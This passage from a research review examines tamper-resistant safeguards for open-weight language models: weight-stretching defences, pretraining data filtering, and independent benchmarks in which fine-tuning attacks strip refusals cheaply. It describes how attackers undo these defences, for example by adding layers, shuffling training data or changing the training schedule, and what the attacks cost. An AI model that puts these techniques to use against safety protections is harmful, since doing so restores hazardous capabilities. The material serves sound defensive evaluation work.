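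Stretching a layer would normally wreck the model. The researchers' method, spectral deformation (SpecDef), adds a second layer that shrinks the result by the same amount, so the model behaves exactly as before until somebody tries to train it. Suppose two weights are both 1, so an input passes through unchanged. If the first becomes 1,000 and the second 0.001, the input still passes through unchanged. But if training then raises the second weight by 0.001, the output doubles, whereas the same increase would have changed the original model's output by 0.1%.

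SpecDef takes less than 15 seconds to alter ten layers of the smaller gpt-oss model. Ordinary test scores changed by at most one point, even with a multiplier of a billion. With a large enough multiplier, harmful fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model failed at every learning rate the researchers tried, because the model broke down within a few steps. The ten earlier defences in the comparison, including TAR and RepNoise, all failed. Attacks using three training methods designed to cope with uneven curvature also failed against SpecDef once the multiplier was high enough. In some cases, small multipliers made the attack faster.

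SpecDef has a large drawback in that it obstructs all training, whether harmful or not. A hospital adapting the model to its own records would meet the same obstacle as an attacker, so SpecDef would fail the fourth condition for a good defence and remove much of the value of open weights. Rosati and colleagues suggest that future versions might affect only certain kinds of data, but nobody has built one yet.

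The word "provably" also needs some care, because the standard formulas behind the theory give a number of steps that will always be enough for a loss with a given maximum curvature. For ordinary gradient descent on a smooth loss, that number grows with the square of the curvature. For the best method of its type on a bowl-shaped loss, it grows only with the square root, so a hundredfold increase in curvature means ten times as many steps. Higher curvature weakens this guarantee for the person doing the training, but a particular attack might still finish sooner, so the evidence that real attacks fail comes from the experiments.

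### Why the weights' owner has the last move

An attacker can also escape the narrow valley in the loss by rescaling the coordinates that describe the weights. With the right scale in the steep direction, the valley becomes a round bowl, and gradient descent can reach the bottom in a single step. The task stays the same, and anyone who has the weights can make this change.

Rosati and colleagues proved a version of this for their own method and all methods like it. They first showed that altering the weight matrices is the only way to raise the curvature without limit while leaving the model's answers unchanged. This assumes that the training data stay within some fixed size and that the other parts of the network, such as the functions between layers, can't magnify their inputs very much. Both assumptions are reasonable for current language models. They proved this for a simple type of network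 and extended it to common designs under further technical conditions.

The second result shows how many added layers are enough to undo the defence. Let M be the largest stretch in any layer and n the number of layers. By adding at most (k − 1) × n layers, an attacker can spread out the stretch so that no layer has more than the k-th root of M, without changing the model's answers. If M is one million, k = 3 reduces the largest stretch to 100, and k = 6 reduces it to 10.

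The defence can make an attack take several times more compute, but not millions of times more. Squaring the multiplier, from a million to a trillion, takes the developer no extra effort, but it only doubles the k that the attacker needs to get back to the same stretch. Model size and the attacker's compute both grow in proportion to k.

The experimental results are consistent with this. After the researchers stretched one layer of the 8-billion-parameter model by a factor of a billion, adding three layers was enough for harmful training to succeed in 30 steps. They also tested a 360-million-parameter model in which they had altered nearly every layer. Undoing a multiplier of 100,000 made the protected model about four times as large, and undoing one of 10 million made it about ten times as large. In the second case, the memory needed for training rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and the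 time per step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. An ordinary gaming computer could handle that, but the same proportional increase would be a serious expense for the largest open-weight models.

Even this may overstate the protection. The researchers concede that an attacker who recognises the added layers could simply merge them with their neighbours and recover the original model. They didn't try to disguise the layers, because their theorem shows that the method would still fail if they did.

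Strictly, the theorem covers only changes that leave a model's answers the same. TAR, RepNoise and SEAM all change how a model responds to harmful text, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Rosati and colleagues argue that it applies in effect, because any method that works by prolonging harmful training must use one of the three ways of slowing it, and only curvature gives the developer much control. Their argument is plausible but not a proof, and it doesn't cover methods that work on some other principle.

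Attackers have more options than the theorem covers. Any guarantee about how long an attacker must train assumes certain starting weights, a network structure and a kind of training step. The developer can set these in the laboratory, but not after the weights are released. An attacker can use another training method, restructure the network, edit the weights without training or use prompts to get around the refusals. The 2026 paper also leaves out attackers who can afford to train a new model on the protected model's answers.

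Rosati and colleagues therefore separate safety from security. They use "safety" to mean preventing accidents, such as the loss of refusals through harmless fine-tuning. Nobody is trying to defeat the protection in these cases, so a defence that any determined expert could undo might still work well. Security means stopping people who do want to defeat it, and they expect these methods to deter only attackers with little skill or money. For stronger guarantees, they look beyond training to special hardware and encryption that would control how the weights can run. Developers can also avoid the problem by leaving hazardous knowledge out of the training data, because a faster training method can't recover knowledge the weights never contained.

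## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training makes a model less likely to help with dangerous requests but leaves its dangerous knowledge in place, so anyone who removes the refusals can get at that knowledge. A developer can limit the damage by filtering the pre-training data, which means searching the collected text before training starts and leaving out material on a hazardous subject. If someone strips the refusals from a well-filtered model, it will try to answer a question about a pathogen but get it mostly wrong.

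Training on ten or a hundred examples is enough to make a model give answers it already has. To undo filtering, an attacker has to find text that covers the missing subject and train the model on it until it learns the facts. In published results, the amount of text needed ranges from about 100,000 tokens to more than 300 million.

### How a filter works

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without filtering the data. Each was trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a final stage richer in science and instructions. The filtering was meant to remove research biology relevant to biological weapons, such as work on making viruses more infectious. This research served as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge of the weapons themselves.

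Reading more than 400 million documents closely would cost too much, so the filter has two stages:

1. A program checks every document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model compiled from 15,231 research papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training data. About 92% of the pre-training documents passed at this point.
2. A classifier, a small model that sorts texts into categories, reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The developer discards those above a chosen threshold and keeps the others.

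The first stage takes little computation but is imprecise. In tests, the word list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but in a sample that included ordinary web pages, only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The second stage returns some of the irrelevant documents to the training data. The whole process, including compiling the list and training the classifier, took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

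The researchers mainly compared two filters. The strong filter discarded everything the word list flagged. The weak filter did the same for most of training but added the classifier in the final stage.

| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, main stage | none | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Documents removed, final stage | none | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
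| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge exam | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

### What the filtered models knew

The researchers had to clean up the biology exam before it could measure knowledge. Always choosing the longest option scored 46%, and three other models all answered the same 405 questions correctly without seeing the question text. The researchers dropped those 405 from the multiple-choice test. In the version with hidden options, they checked which of the four answers the model assigned the highest probability, without showing it the answers side by side.

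The filtered models did about as well as guessing, which scores 25%, when the options were hidden, but they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the options were visible. Some of this remaining lead may come from skill at ruling out unlikely answers, but the test can't measure how much.

Filtering hardly reduced the model's other abilities. The strong filter lowered the general knowledge score by about 4% of its starting value, a much smaller drop than TAR caused. The weak filter's higher average comes largely from one reading test, so it is poor evidence that filtering improves a model. Standard exams could also miss losses in narrower fields, and the strong filter removed about one in twelve documents.

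A more serious limit is that the unfiltered model didn't know much biology either. It scored 43% on the same multiple-choice questions, while a Llama model of similar size scored 65%. A stronger model might learn more from whatever the filter misses. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering. Filtering is also harder when web text is in many languages, and a developer may discover that a filter failed only after an expensive training run has ended.

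### Teaching the subject back

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers. The test was demanding because these included papers that the exam questions were drawn from. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models protected by existing post-training methods. An attack on the models' internal activity raised their multiple-choice scores, but it failed when the answer options were hidden.

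After harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles, the filtered models knew no more hazardous biology than before. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text. A business can therefore adapt a filtered model without accidentally restoring the missing knowledge, although doing so may still weaken the model's refusals.

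The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount", since anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect a shortage of good training text to limit attackers more than the price of computing. How scarce the data is depends on the field. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes filtering as the usual safeguard for models trained on biological sequences. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. But many viral genomes are in public databases, so an attacker wouldn't have to write the missing data or pay experts for it.

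Later experiments used medicine as the unwanted subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, because small models know too little about weapons for a useful test. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens, so that a single medical sentence didn't cause a whole article to be removed. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the equivalent was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Restoring the lost ability took 13 times as much text after token filtering, and 1.5 times as much after document filtering, as it did after unlearning, a kind of post-training that tries to erase a subject.

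The absolute effort is hard to judge from those ratios, and the newest figures for it are low. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of the training text for a model with about 1 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on roughly 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about the length of a short novel, then made the model as good at predicting such papers as an unfiltered one. To make this harder, they added one step after every 50 steps of pre-training that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many, which the researchers still call a small amount.

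(O'Brien's team had tried a different addition, mixing in biology papers rewritten to be false. It brought no clear benefit, and often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology.)

The gap between 100,000 and 300 million tokens is probably due largely to what the two studies measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style before it learns many facts. Exam questions depend more on facts, which someone building a weapon would also need. The models, subjects and filters also differed, so neither number is a reliable estimate for a large modern model. Filtering can make relearning much slower, as the exam result shows, but the lower figure is a good reason not to assume that it will for every model.

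### The gpt-oss comparison

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss looks like evidence against filtering. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI screened the training text with a hazardous-material filter built for GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets by about half. To see whether the cut mattered, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained without the same cut. They first trained both models to stop refusing. They expected o4-mini to be better at biology, but it wasn't. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case of ineffective filtering.

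It was a weak test of filtering, though. A fact that appears in fifty papers will almost certainly appear in some of the twenty-five that remain, so halving the number of papers may leave a model knowing nearly as much. O'Brien's team, by contrast, tried to remove every relevant document. The comparison also doesn't show whether the separate screen for hazardous text worked, because the stated difference between the two models was the halving. It does suggest that a developer gains little by removing only some of the material on a subject.

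Wallace and colleagues found the result somewhat reassuring because, if twice as much biology text made so little difference to o4-mini, an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more of it. They didn't test this, and they acknowledge that putting the filtered documents back might make the model more capable.

It is hard to tell whether other companies filter more thoroughly. In 2025, O'Brien's team found that several leading developers mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a recent language model, lists the removal of duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. It defers detection tailored to individual harms to future training.

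### Giving the model the missing facts

A filtered model can still use the missing knowledge if someone supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 difficult questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even with the abstract, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

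The researchers point out that a person who can find the right passage could read it without a model's help. This argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a project that draws on many technical papers, which a beginner may be unable to find, understand or combine. OpenAI's wider tests of gpt-oss suggest that access to sources matters, since most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. Filtering therefore works best for facts that are hard to look up, and may do no more than make someone search the web for published ones.

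### Why the same method fails for values

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering a whole scientific or engineering field out of the training data can build a fairly durable limit into a model, while filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, does not. O'Brien's team suggests this is because technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents, so removing those documents leaves a real gap. Abuse needs no special knowledge, since a model that has learned ordinary language already has the words for an insult and can learn to use them from a few examples.

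The best test of this comes from research on safety pretraining, which tries to instil values during the first stage of training instead of afterwards. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of text, then gave them all the same kind of refusal training. Almost no harmful requests succeeded after that. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics and tested them again.

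| Text used in pre-training | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated completely safe | 43.8% |
| Safe text plus unsafe text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Leaving out the unsafe text made the refusals slightly less durable. They became more durable only when the researchers added material about harm and why to avoid it. Marking unsafe passages with a warning tag during pre-training brought the figure down to about 8%. A separate procedure can use the tag to steer the model away from unsafe text as it writes, but anyone running a private copy could skip it.

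This complicates the conclusion of Casper's team but doesn't overturn it. What a developer adds to the pre-training data can apparently make values more resistant to accidental erosion. But Maini's team tested only harmless fine-tuning, and deliberate removal is much harder to withstand. When O'Brien's team fine-tuned two of these models on 3,900 harmful examples, the one trained on filtered text was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. It was also considerably more vulnerable to some attacks that use prompts alone. The team didn't test the full mixture with moral lessons, and the models were small.

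A model that knows nothing about a field can still learn to refuse questions about it. When Rathi and Radford taught their models to decline health questions, the model trained with medical tokens removed refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The model trained without medical documents did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. They think the token-filtered model was learning to separate unfamiliar words from familiar ones, which wouldn't work for toxicity because toxic remarks use familiar words. These refusals came from fine-tuning, so someone could presumably remove them the same way. The model would still lack the filtered knowledge, but it would keep its other abilities. It might be useless to someone working on a pathogen and still be able to write convincing scams or abuse.

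Political censorship can work by omission too. *Position* (2026) warns that developers can filter out particular facts or historical events, which a model can then supply only if someone later trains it on them or includes them in the prompt. DeepSeek's R1 had already learned the facts that its stock answers left out, so Perplexity mainly had to train it to state them. A model trained without any text about Tiananmen would be harder to repair, but not very hard, because histories and news archives contain the missing information. Filtering would therefore be less durable as political censorship than as a way to withhold rare technical knowledge.

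### When the harmful skill is also the useful one

Filtering works best when a developer can remove a subject without losing much else, but medicine and biology are hard to separate. In Glarou and Jaggi's larger experiment, filtering out medical documents raised the model's loss by 1.27 on medical answers, 0.44 on biology answers and only 0.03 on general subjects. Their extra training steps against medicine were more selective, raising the loss by 4.09 on medical answers and 0.59 on biology answers.

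Casper's team cites evidence that filtering only niche scientific topics isn't durable, perhaps because a model trained on the surrounding field needs only a little text to fill the gap. Developers can make a topic harder to relearn by removing more of that field, but removing too much makes the model worse for biologists.

Finding software flaws is the hardest case, and Casper's team leaves it open. A programmer looking for a weakness to repair does much the same work as an attacker looking for one to exploit, and both learn from the same code and bug reports. Removing all that material would make the model worse at writing secure software.

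Removing only texts about hacking might not help much, because skill at hacking comes from being good at programming in general. Wallace and colleagues found that when gpt-oss failed at hacking exercises, it was mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools or giving up too soon. Training on the exercises barely improved its results. Developers of AI agents are trying to fix these weaknesses for ordinary customers, and as they do, a model can become better at attacking software without being trained on more texts about attacks.

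## Independent tests of protected models

Most of the favourable results for tamper-resistant training come from the people who invented the methods. Qi, Wei and colleagues from Princeton and Google independently repeated the tests in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and got much worse results. They chose RepNoise, which scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text, and TAR, which trains the model against simulated attacks, because the developers had said clearly what each method should withstand. They attacked the released models only by fine-tuning, which both methods were meant to resist.

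### Small changes that reversed the results

In the conference version of their paper, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe four changes to the original tests, each of which was enough to weaken or reverse a published result.

RepNoise's developers had always used the attacker's training examples in the same order, so their test gave the same result every time. In one test, Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times at three training speeds. At two of those speeds, the worst of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected Llama 2 after the same attack. With the original order they reproduced the published figures, so those figures were accurate but came from a single run that happened to go well for the defence.

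TAR had the same weakness. Its developers reported that two of their attacks on the biology model failed completely and that a third brought its score on the hazardous-biology exam back to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each of the three attacks five times, the best run of each attack passed 60%, close to the model's score before it was protected.

The independent testers also replaced the developers' training programs with a widely used standard one. The attacks then succeeded more consistently, and models protected with RepNoise resisted them no better than unprotected ones. Because of an error in the original RepNoise program, the attacker's training covered predicting the questions and even blank filler, as well as the harmful answers, which may have made the attack weaker than it should have been. RepNoise's test set also overlapped with the data used for training and attacking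 the model, which contained 75.3% of the test questions.

Qi and colleagues noticed that in failed attacks on TAR, the loss jumped during the first few steps, probably because very large changes to the weights were damaging the model. An attack with a slightly different training schedule avoided this jump and recovered most of the biology score every time, using no more computing. TAR's protection seems to have depended largely on the attacker's training going wrong at the start.

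The last change was to the wording around the exam questions. The first released TAR model scored about 25%, no better than guessing, when the researchers gave it bare questions and took the most probable letter as its answer. When they put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read what it wrote, it scored above 45%. Its weights were the same in both tests, so it still had much of the knowledge it was supposed to have lost. Tamirisa and colleagues released a second model after cleaning their training data, and it did not have this problem.

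An attacker needed no extra skill or money to make these changes. Any of them could happen by accident, when someone uses ordinary software or tries again after a failure.

### Damage the original tests missed

Qi and colleagues found other problems with the second TAR model when they compared it with the original Llama 3 8B on a wider range of tests than TAR's developers had used.

| Test | Without TAR | With TAR |
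|---|---|---|
| General knowledge exam | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| Programming | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered, first set | 4.3% | 18.8% |
| Harmful requests answered, second set | 22.2% | 32.2% |

The loss the developers had reported, on the general knowledge exam, is the smallest in the table. That exam takes the most probable letter as the model's answer, so it can't detect trouble writing sentences. The mathematics test requires written working, and the protected model's answers were often nonsense. It also wrote nonsense in reply to many harmless biology questions, from a set that included "What is microbiology?" It answered more harmful requests of other kinds than before, perhaps because the training against biology had undone some of its refusal training.

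Both methods were also supposed to remove harmful information, but the tests suggest they only hid it. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model recovered most of its biology score after training on the general material that TAR was designed to preserve. Neither training set contained the missing information, so it must still have been in the weights. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models gained no hazardous knowledge from harmless fine-tuning.

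These tests covered only two methods, on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Qi and colleagues accept that improved versions might do better, and that even the current ones may make attacks harder in some cases. The work's lasting value is probably its list of ways a test can overstate a method's protection, since any of them could affect tests of other methods.

### TamperBench

*TamperBench*, by Hossain and colleagues, provides a common set of attacks for comparing defences. Its 21 models had up to 8 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They included five protected versions of the same Llama 3 model, using weights that each defence's developers had published.

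The nine kinds of tampering were two forms of harmless fine-tuning (to imitate accidents), six forms of harmful fine-tuning, and one attack on the model's internal activity while it runs. For each of the 189 pairings of a model with a kind of tampering, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings, making 7,560 trials in all. For each pairing, the researchers kept the most harmful result among the trials in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its ability.

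Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Unprotected models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective method combined fine-tuning with a technique from jailbreak prompts. It produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Plain harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.81 or 0.82, so an attacker would lose little by using the simpler method.

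Some small models scored lower because their answers were vaguer and less convincing, not because they refused much more often. After harmful tampering, the smallest Qwen base model refused 12% of requests and the 8-billion-parameter one refused 10%. Ordinary post-training made no consistent difference. It slightly lowered the scores of Qwen models after tampering and slightly raised those of Llama models.

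The researchers also ran a smaller test on larger models, with 30 trials and 64 harmful examples. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter versions under the same kind of attack. Two models are too few to establish that larger ones are easier to alter, but the results give no reason to think that size protects them.

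### How the defences did

Of the five published defences, TAR reduced the worst case most, from 0.88 to 0.76. After harmful tampering, the TAR model still refused 38% of requests, compared with 10% for the unprotected one. But before any tampering, TAR had already cut the model's score on the general exam from about 0.45 to 0.18. The exam has ten options per question, so guessing would score about 0.10. Part of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but accepting those with a more lenient grader raised the score only to 0.24, a little over half of the original.

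It is unclear how well TAR protects a model. Under a second automatic grader, the average harmfulness after malicious attacks was 0.41 with TAR and 0.76 without it, a much larger difference than the main grader found in the worst case. The test may also have been unfair to TAR. Qi and colleagues note that the only TAR model available to them was the one trained to withhold biology knowledge. If Hossain and colleagues also used that model, they tested it on refusals it was not trained to protect.

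The other four published defences barely helped against deliberate attacks. One of them, CRL, trains a model to keep its internal activity on harmful and harmless requests far apart. The worst-case score was 0.87 with CRL and 0.88 without it. CRL helped more after harmless fine-tuning, when the average score was 0.26 with it and 0.35 without it.

Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven defences from their published descriptions and applied each to three models. On two of the models, four of the defences (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left the average harmfulness score across malicious attacks within 0.04 of the score with no protection. Two others reduced the Llama models' exam scores from about 0.4 to less than 0.1, and the tampered models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. The rebuilt TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other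 two.

A defence can do badly in such a test because of poor setup. The researchers used the settings recommended in the original papers, which may not suit every model. For one of the two defences that ruined the Llama models, plain training on the same data did just as much damage, so the data or settings may have caused the damage, rather than the method itself.

They therefore adjusted the settings of two defences against a much weaker attack, limited to at most 64 training steps with only 2% harmful examples, and searched again for the most effective attack within those limits. The attack gave an unprotected Qwen3-8B a harmfulness score of 0.56, and Booster cut this to 0.07. On a Llama base model, Booster reduced the score only from 0.56 to 0.41, and a version of TAR reduced another Llama model's score from 0.39 to 0.22. Under the full-strength attack, models protected by any version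 of either defence still scored 0.82 or higher.

The weak attack resembles what might happen when a business trains a model on customer messages without noticing that a few are harmful. A defence like Booster could help in that case, at least on some models, but it would do little against someone who can train for longer on more harmful material.

The study's summary also changed. In the February 2026 abstract, Hossain and colleagues wrote that a method called Triplet, apparently the one they later called CRL, "emerges as a leading alignment-stage defense". In the version for a conference that August, they dropped this claim and concluded that current defences largely fail. Both statements can be true, since a method can be the best available and still not work well, but a reader of the earlier abstract could easily have taken "leading" to mean effective.

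The study is not fully independent either. Two of its authors helped develop CRL, and a third helped develop another published defence. This is little reason to doubt the results, since they are unfavourable to both defences.

The attacks above mostly involve training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that defences built against fine-tuning can also fail against changes that need no training and take less compute.

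### Claimed and independently found resistance

Casper and colleagues reviewed this research and found that protected models resist much less fine-tuning in independent tests than their developers claim. Developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. In independent tests, the best result was resistance to several hundred training steps, and ordinary safety training failed within dozens of steps. Methods that withstood several rounds of fine-tuning tended to substantially reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

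A training step usually uses a batch of examples, so with 32 examples per batch, 300 steps cover 9,600 examples. A claim of "thousands of examples" and a finding of "hundreds of steps" might therefore describe the same amount of training.

The comparison is fairer for TAR because the claimed resistance and the attacks are both measured in steps. Qi and colleagues broke it with attacks of 1,000 steps, a fifth of the 5,000 its developers first claimed it could resist. The developers later made a lower claim, which is consistent with this result.

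RepNoise's developers reported that it resisted training on 10,000 harmful examples, but Qi and colleagues largely undid it with 100 harmless ones. They went through those 100 examples 25 times, which still took less computing than one pass through 10,000.

Data filtering has the strongest claim to long resistance, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. But that team tested its own models, and TamperBench covers only defences that rely on refusal. Given what happened to TAR, an outside test of filtered models would be very useful.

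### Scoring a model throughout an attack

Most tests measure a model before and after an attack, which gives no information about when its protection failed. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose measuring it every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. At each point they multiply two numbers:

resistance at step t = safety at step t × ability at step t

Safety is the share of questions that the model gets wrong on an exam about hazardous biology. Ability is its average score on three general exams. The overall score is the area under the curve of safety multiplied by ability at each step of the attack. The published scores are all below 1, so they appear to be averages over the attack, meaning the area divided by the number of steps.

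Suppose two models both start with safety of 0.75 and ability of 0.60, which multiply to a score of 0.45. After 500 steps of attack, both have safety of 0.30 and unchanged ability, for a score of 0.18. The first model's safety stays at 0.75 for 400 steps and falls steadily over the last 100, while the second's falls steadily over the first 100 and then stays at 0.30. The two models would score the same if tested only before and after the attack, but averaged over the whole attack, the first scores about 0.42 and the second about 0.21. A third model with safety of 0.90 but ability of only 0.15 throughout would score 0.135, because multiplying the two measures penalises a model that is safe only because it is broken.

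Dahlgren and Muhamed scored 11 models this way, averaging over four attacks. TAR scored lowest, at 0.145 (the paper's text gives 0.161). Two other protected Llama 3 models scored 0.321 and 0.297, and an unprotected Llama 3.1 model of the same size scored 0.316. Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, which has no special protection against tampering, scored highest, at 0.358.

That ranking points to a weakness in the measure. A model that never knew much biology gets a high safety figure from the start and can keep it throughout the attack without resisting it. The measure also treats every wrong answer as safe. Guessing among four options would give a safety figure of about 0.75, but TAR averaged 0.917, so it got only about 8% of the questions right. A model that scores so far below chance is probably failing to give usable answers rather than just lacking knowledge.

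Small differences in the scores mean little, because each exam had only 100 questions. When the researchers changed one ordinary training setting, the unprotected Llama 3.1 model's score moved by 0.022, four times the gap between its score and that of the better of the two protected Llama 3 models. The measure works well for comparing how quickly two versions of the same model fail, but it is less useful for ranking different models. Because it averages over four attacks, it can also hide how well the best one works.

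### Why a failed attack never proves durability

One successful attack proves that a safeguard can be removed with the resources that attack used. A failure shows only that one attempt didn't work, because attacks can fail for reasons unrelated to the strength of the defence. Qi and colleagues found several such reasons: an unlucky order of examples, faulty software, an unsuitable schedule, and a test that missed knowledge the model had retained.

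Repeating the attack helps with bad luck. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that n attempts all fail is:

(1 − p)^n

If an attack has a 20% chance of succeeding on each attempt, a single test would miss the weakness 80% of the time, five tests would miss it 33% of the time, and 40 tests would almost never miss it. But even 40 failed attacks in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a success rate of about 7% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about ten attempts.

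The calculation also applies only to the kind of attack the tester tried. Casper and colleagues point out that testing every combination of training data, method, speed and length would take far too much computing, and that nobody knows which combinations a tester could safely skip. Researchers have hardly begun to test tamper-resistant models against other changes that can weaken safeguards, such as compressing a model or merging it with another.

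More testing is still worthwhile if testers tailor their attacks to the particular defence. Qi and colleagues found their most reliable attack on TAR by working out why earlier attacks had failed. TamperBench, by contrast, applies the same kinds of attack to every model and adjusts only the settings. Its high scores are therefore solid evidence that a defence fails, but a low score would be much weaker evidence that one works.

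Qi and colleagues recommend that developers claim only what they have tested, and compare this to the rating of safes. One American rating certifies that a safe can resist an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for a model might specify the kinds of tampering, the amount of computing power and the acceptable loss of ability. Buyers of a safe can plan around 15 minutes because a guard or an alarm may interrupt the burglar, but nobody interrupts a person working on a private copy of a model, so a rating for open weights could only describe how much work the attacker has to do.

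## The cost of removal compared with the cost of protection

An attack on a private copy of a model takes computing time, training data and skill. Computing is the easiest of these to price, because a simple rule gives the amount of arithmetic in a training run. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) counts about two operations per parameter to pass one token through the model, and about four more to work out how each weight should change:

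operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule works for fine-tuning as well as pre-training, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses it for both. Text that the model trains on five times counts five times.

### A worked example

These illustrative figures assume a model with 7 billion parameters and one processor that costs $3 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's theoretical maximum. They also assume that the attacker updates every weight, succeeds at the first attempt, and pays nothing for data or labour.

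Three dollars an hour is a reasonable price. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), published by a company that rents out processors, puts most on-demand prices between $2 and $7 an hour. Longer contracts cost less. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the hourly price on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

Each token takes 42 billion operations, which gives these costs:

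| Training text | Operations | Time on one processor | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 8.4 × 10^16 | 3.5 minutes | $0.18 |
| 300 million tokens | 1.26 × 10^19 | 8.75 hours | $26 |
| 550 billion tokens | 2.31 × 10^22 | about 16,000 hours | about $48,000 |

Two million tokens is a generous estimate for removing refusals. It would cover 1,000 examples of 400 tokens each, used five times, and many of the experiments needed 100 examples or fewer. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 550 billion tokens and attacked them with roughly 300 million, so training a model took about 1,800 times as much computing as attacking it.

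The real runs were fairly close to these estimates. O'Brien's team used 15,632 H100-hours to train a model. Their attack took about 17 hours on two H200s, or 34 processor-hours, which would cost about $100 at $3 an hour. That is almost four times the estimate, probably because small fine-tuning jobs use the hardware less efficiently. Training the model therefore took about 460 times as many processor-hours as attacking it.

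The example supports the estimate by Casper and colleagues that thousands of training steps cost tens of dollars, but their estimate of a few minutes is optimistic for one processor. Each step of O'Brien's attack covered about 30,000 tokens, so 3,000 such steps would take one processor 2.7 hours and cost $8. An attacker could finish in minutes by using shorter examples or renting dozens of processors at once. Renting more processors adds little to the total cost because each one runs for less time.

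Filtering also does not guarantee that an attacker will need 300 million tokens. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) briefly trained O'Brien's models on hazardous-biology questions. Afterward, the unfiltered model answered 68.9% of the training questions correctly, and the strongly filtered one 58.5%. The filtered model reached 69.3% when the researchers first altered its weights in a way that took little compute and left its answers unchanged.

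The evidence doesn't quite support the researchers' conclusion that filtering may provide little or no resistance once an attacker makes such changes. On questions outside the training set, the filtered model still scored 54.0% after the change, compared with 60.0% for the unfiltered one, and the researchers ran each attack only three times. But the gap was 14.7 points before the change, so an attacker could close more than half of it at almost no cost.

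### The largest models

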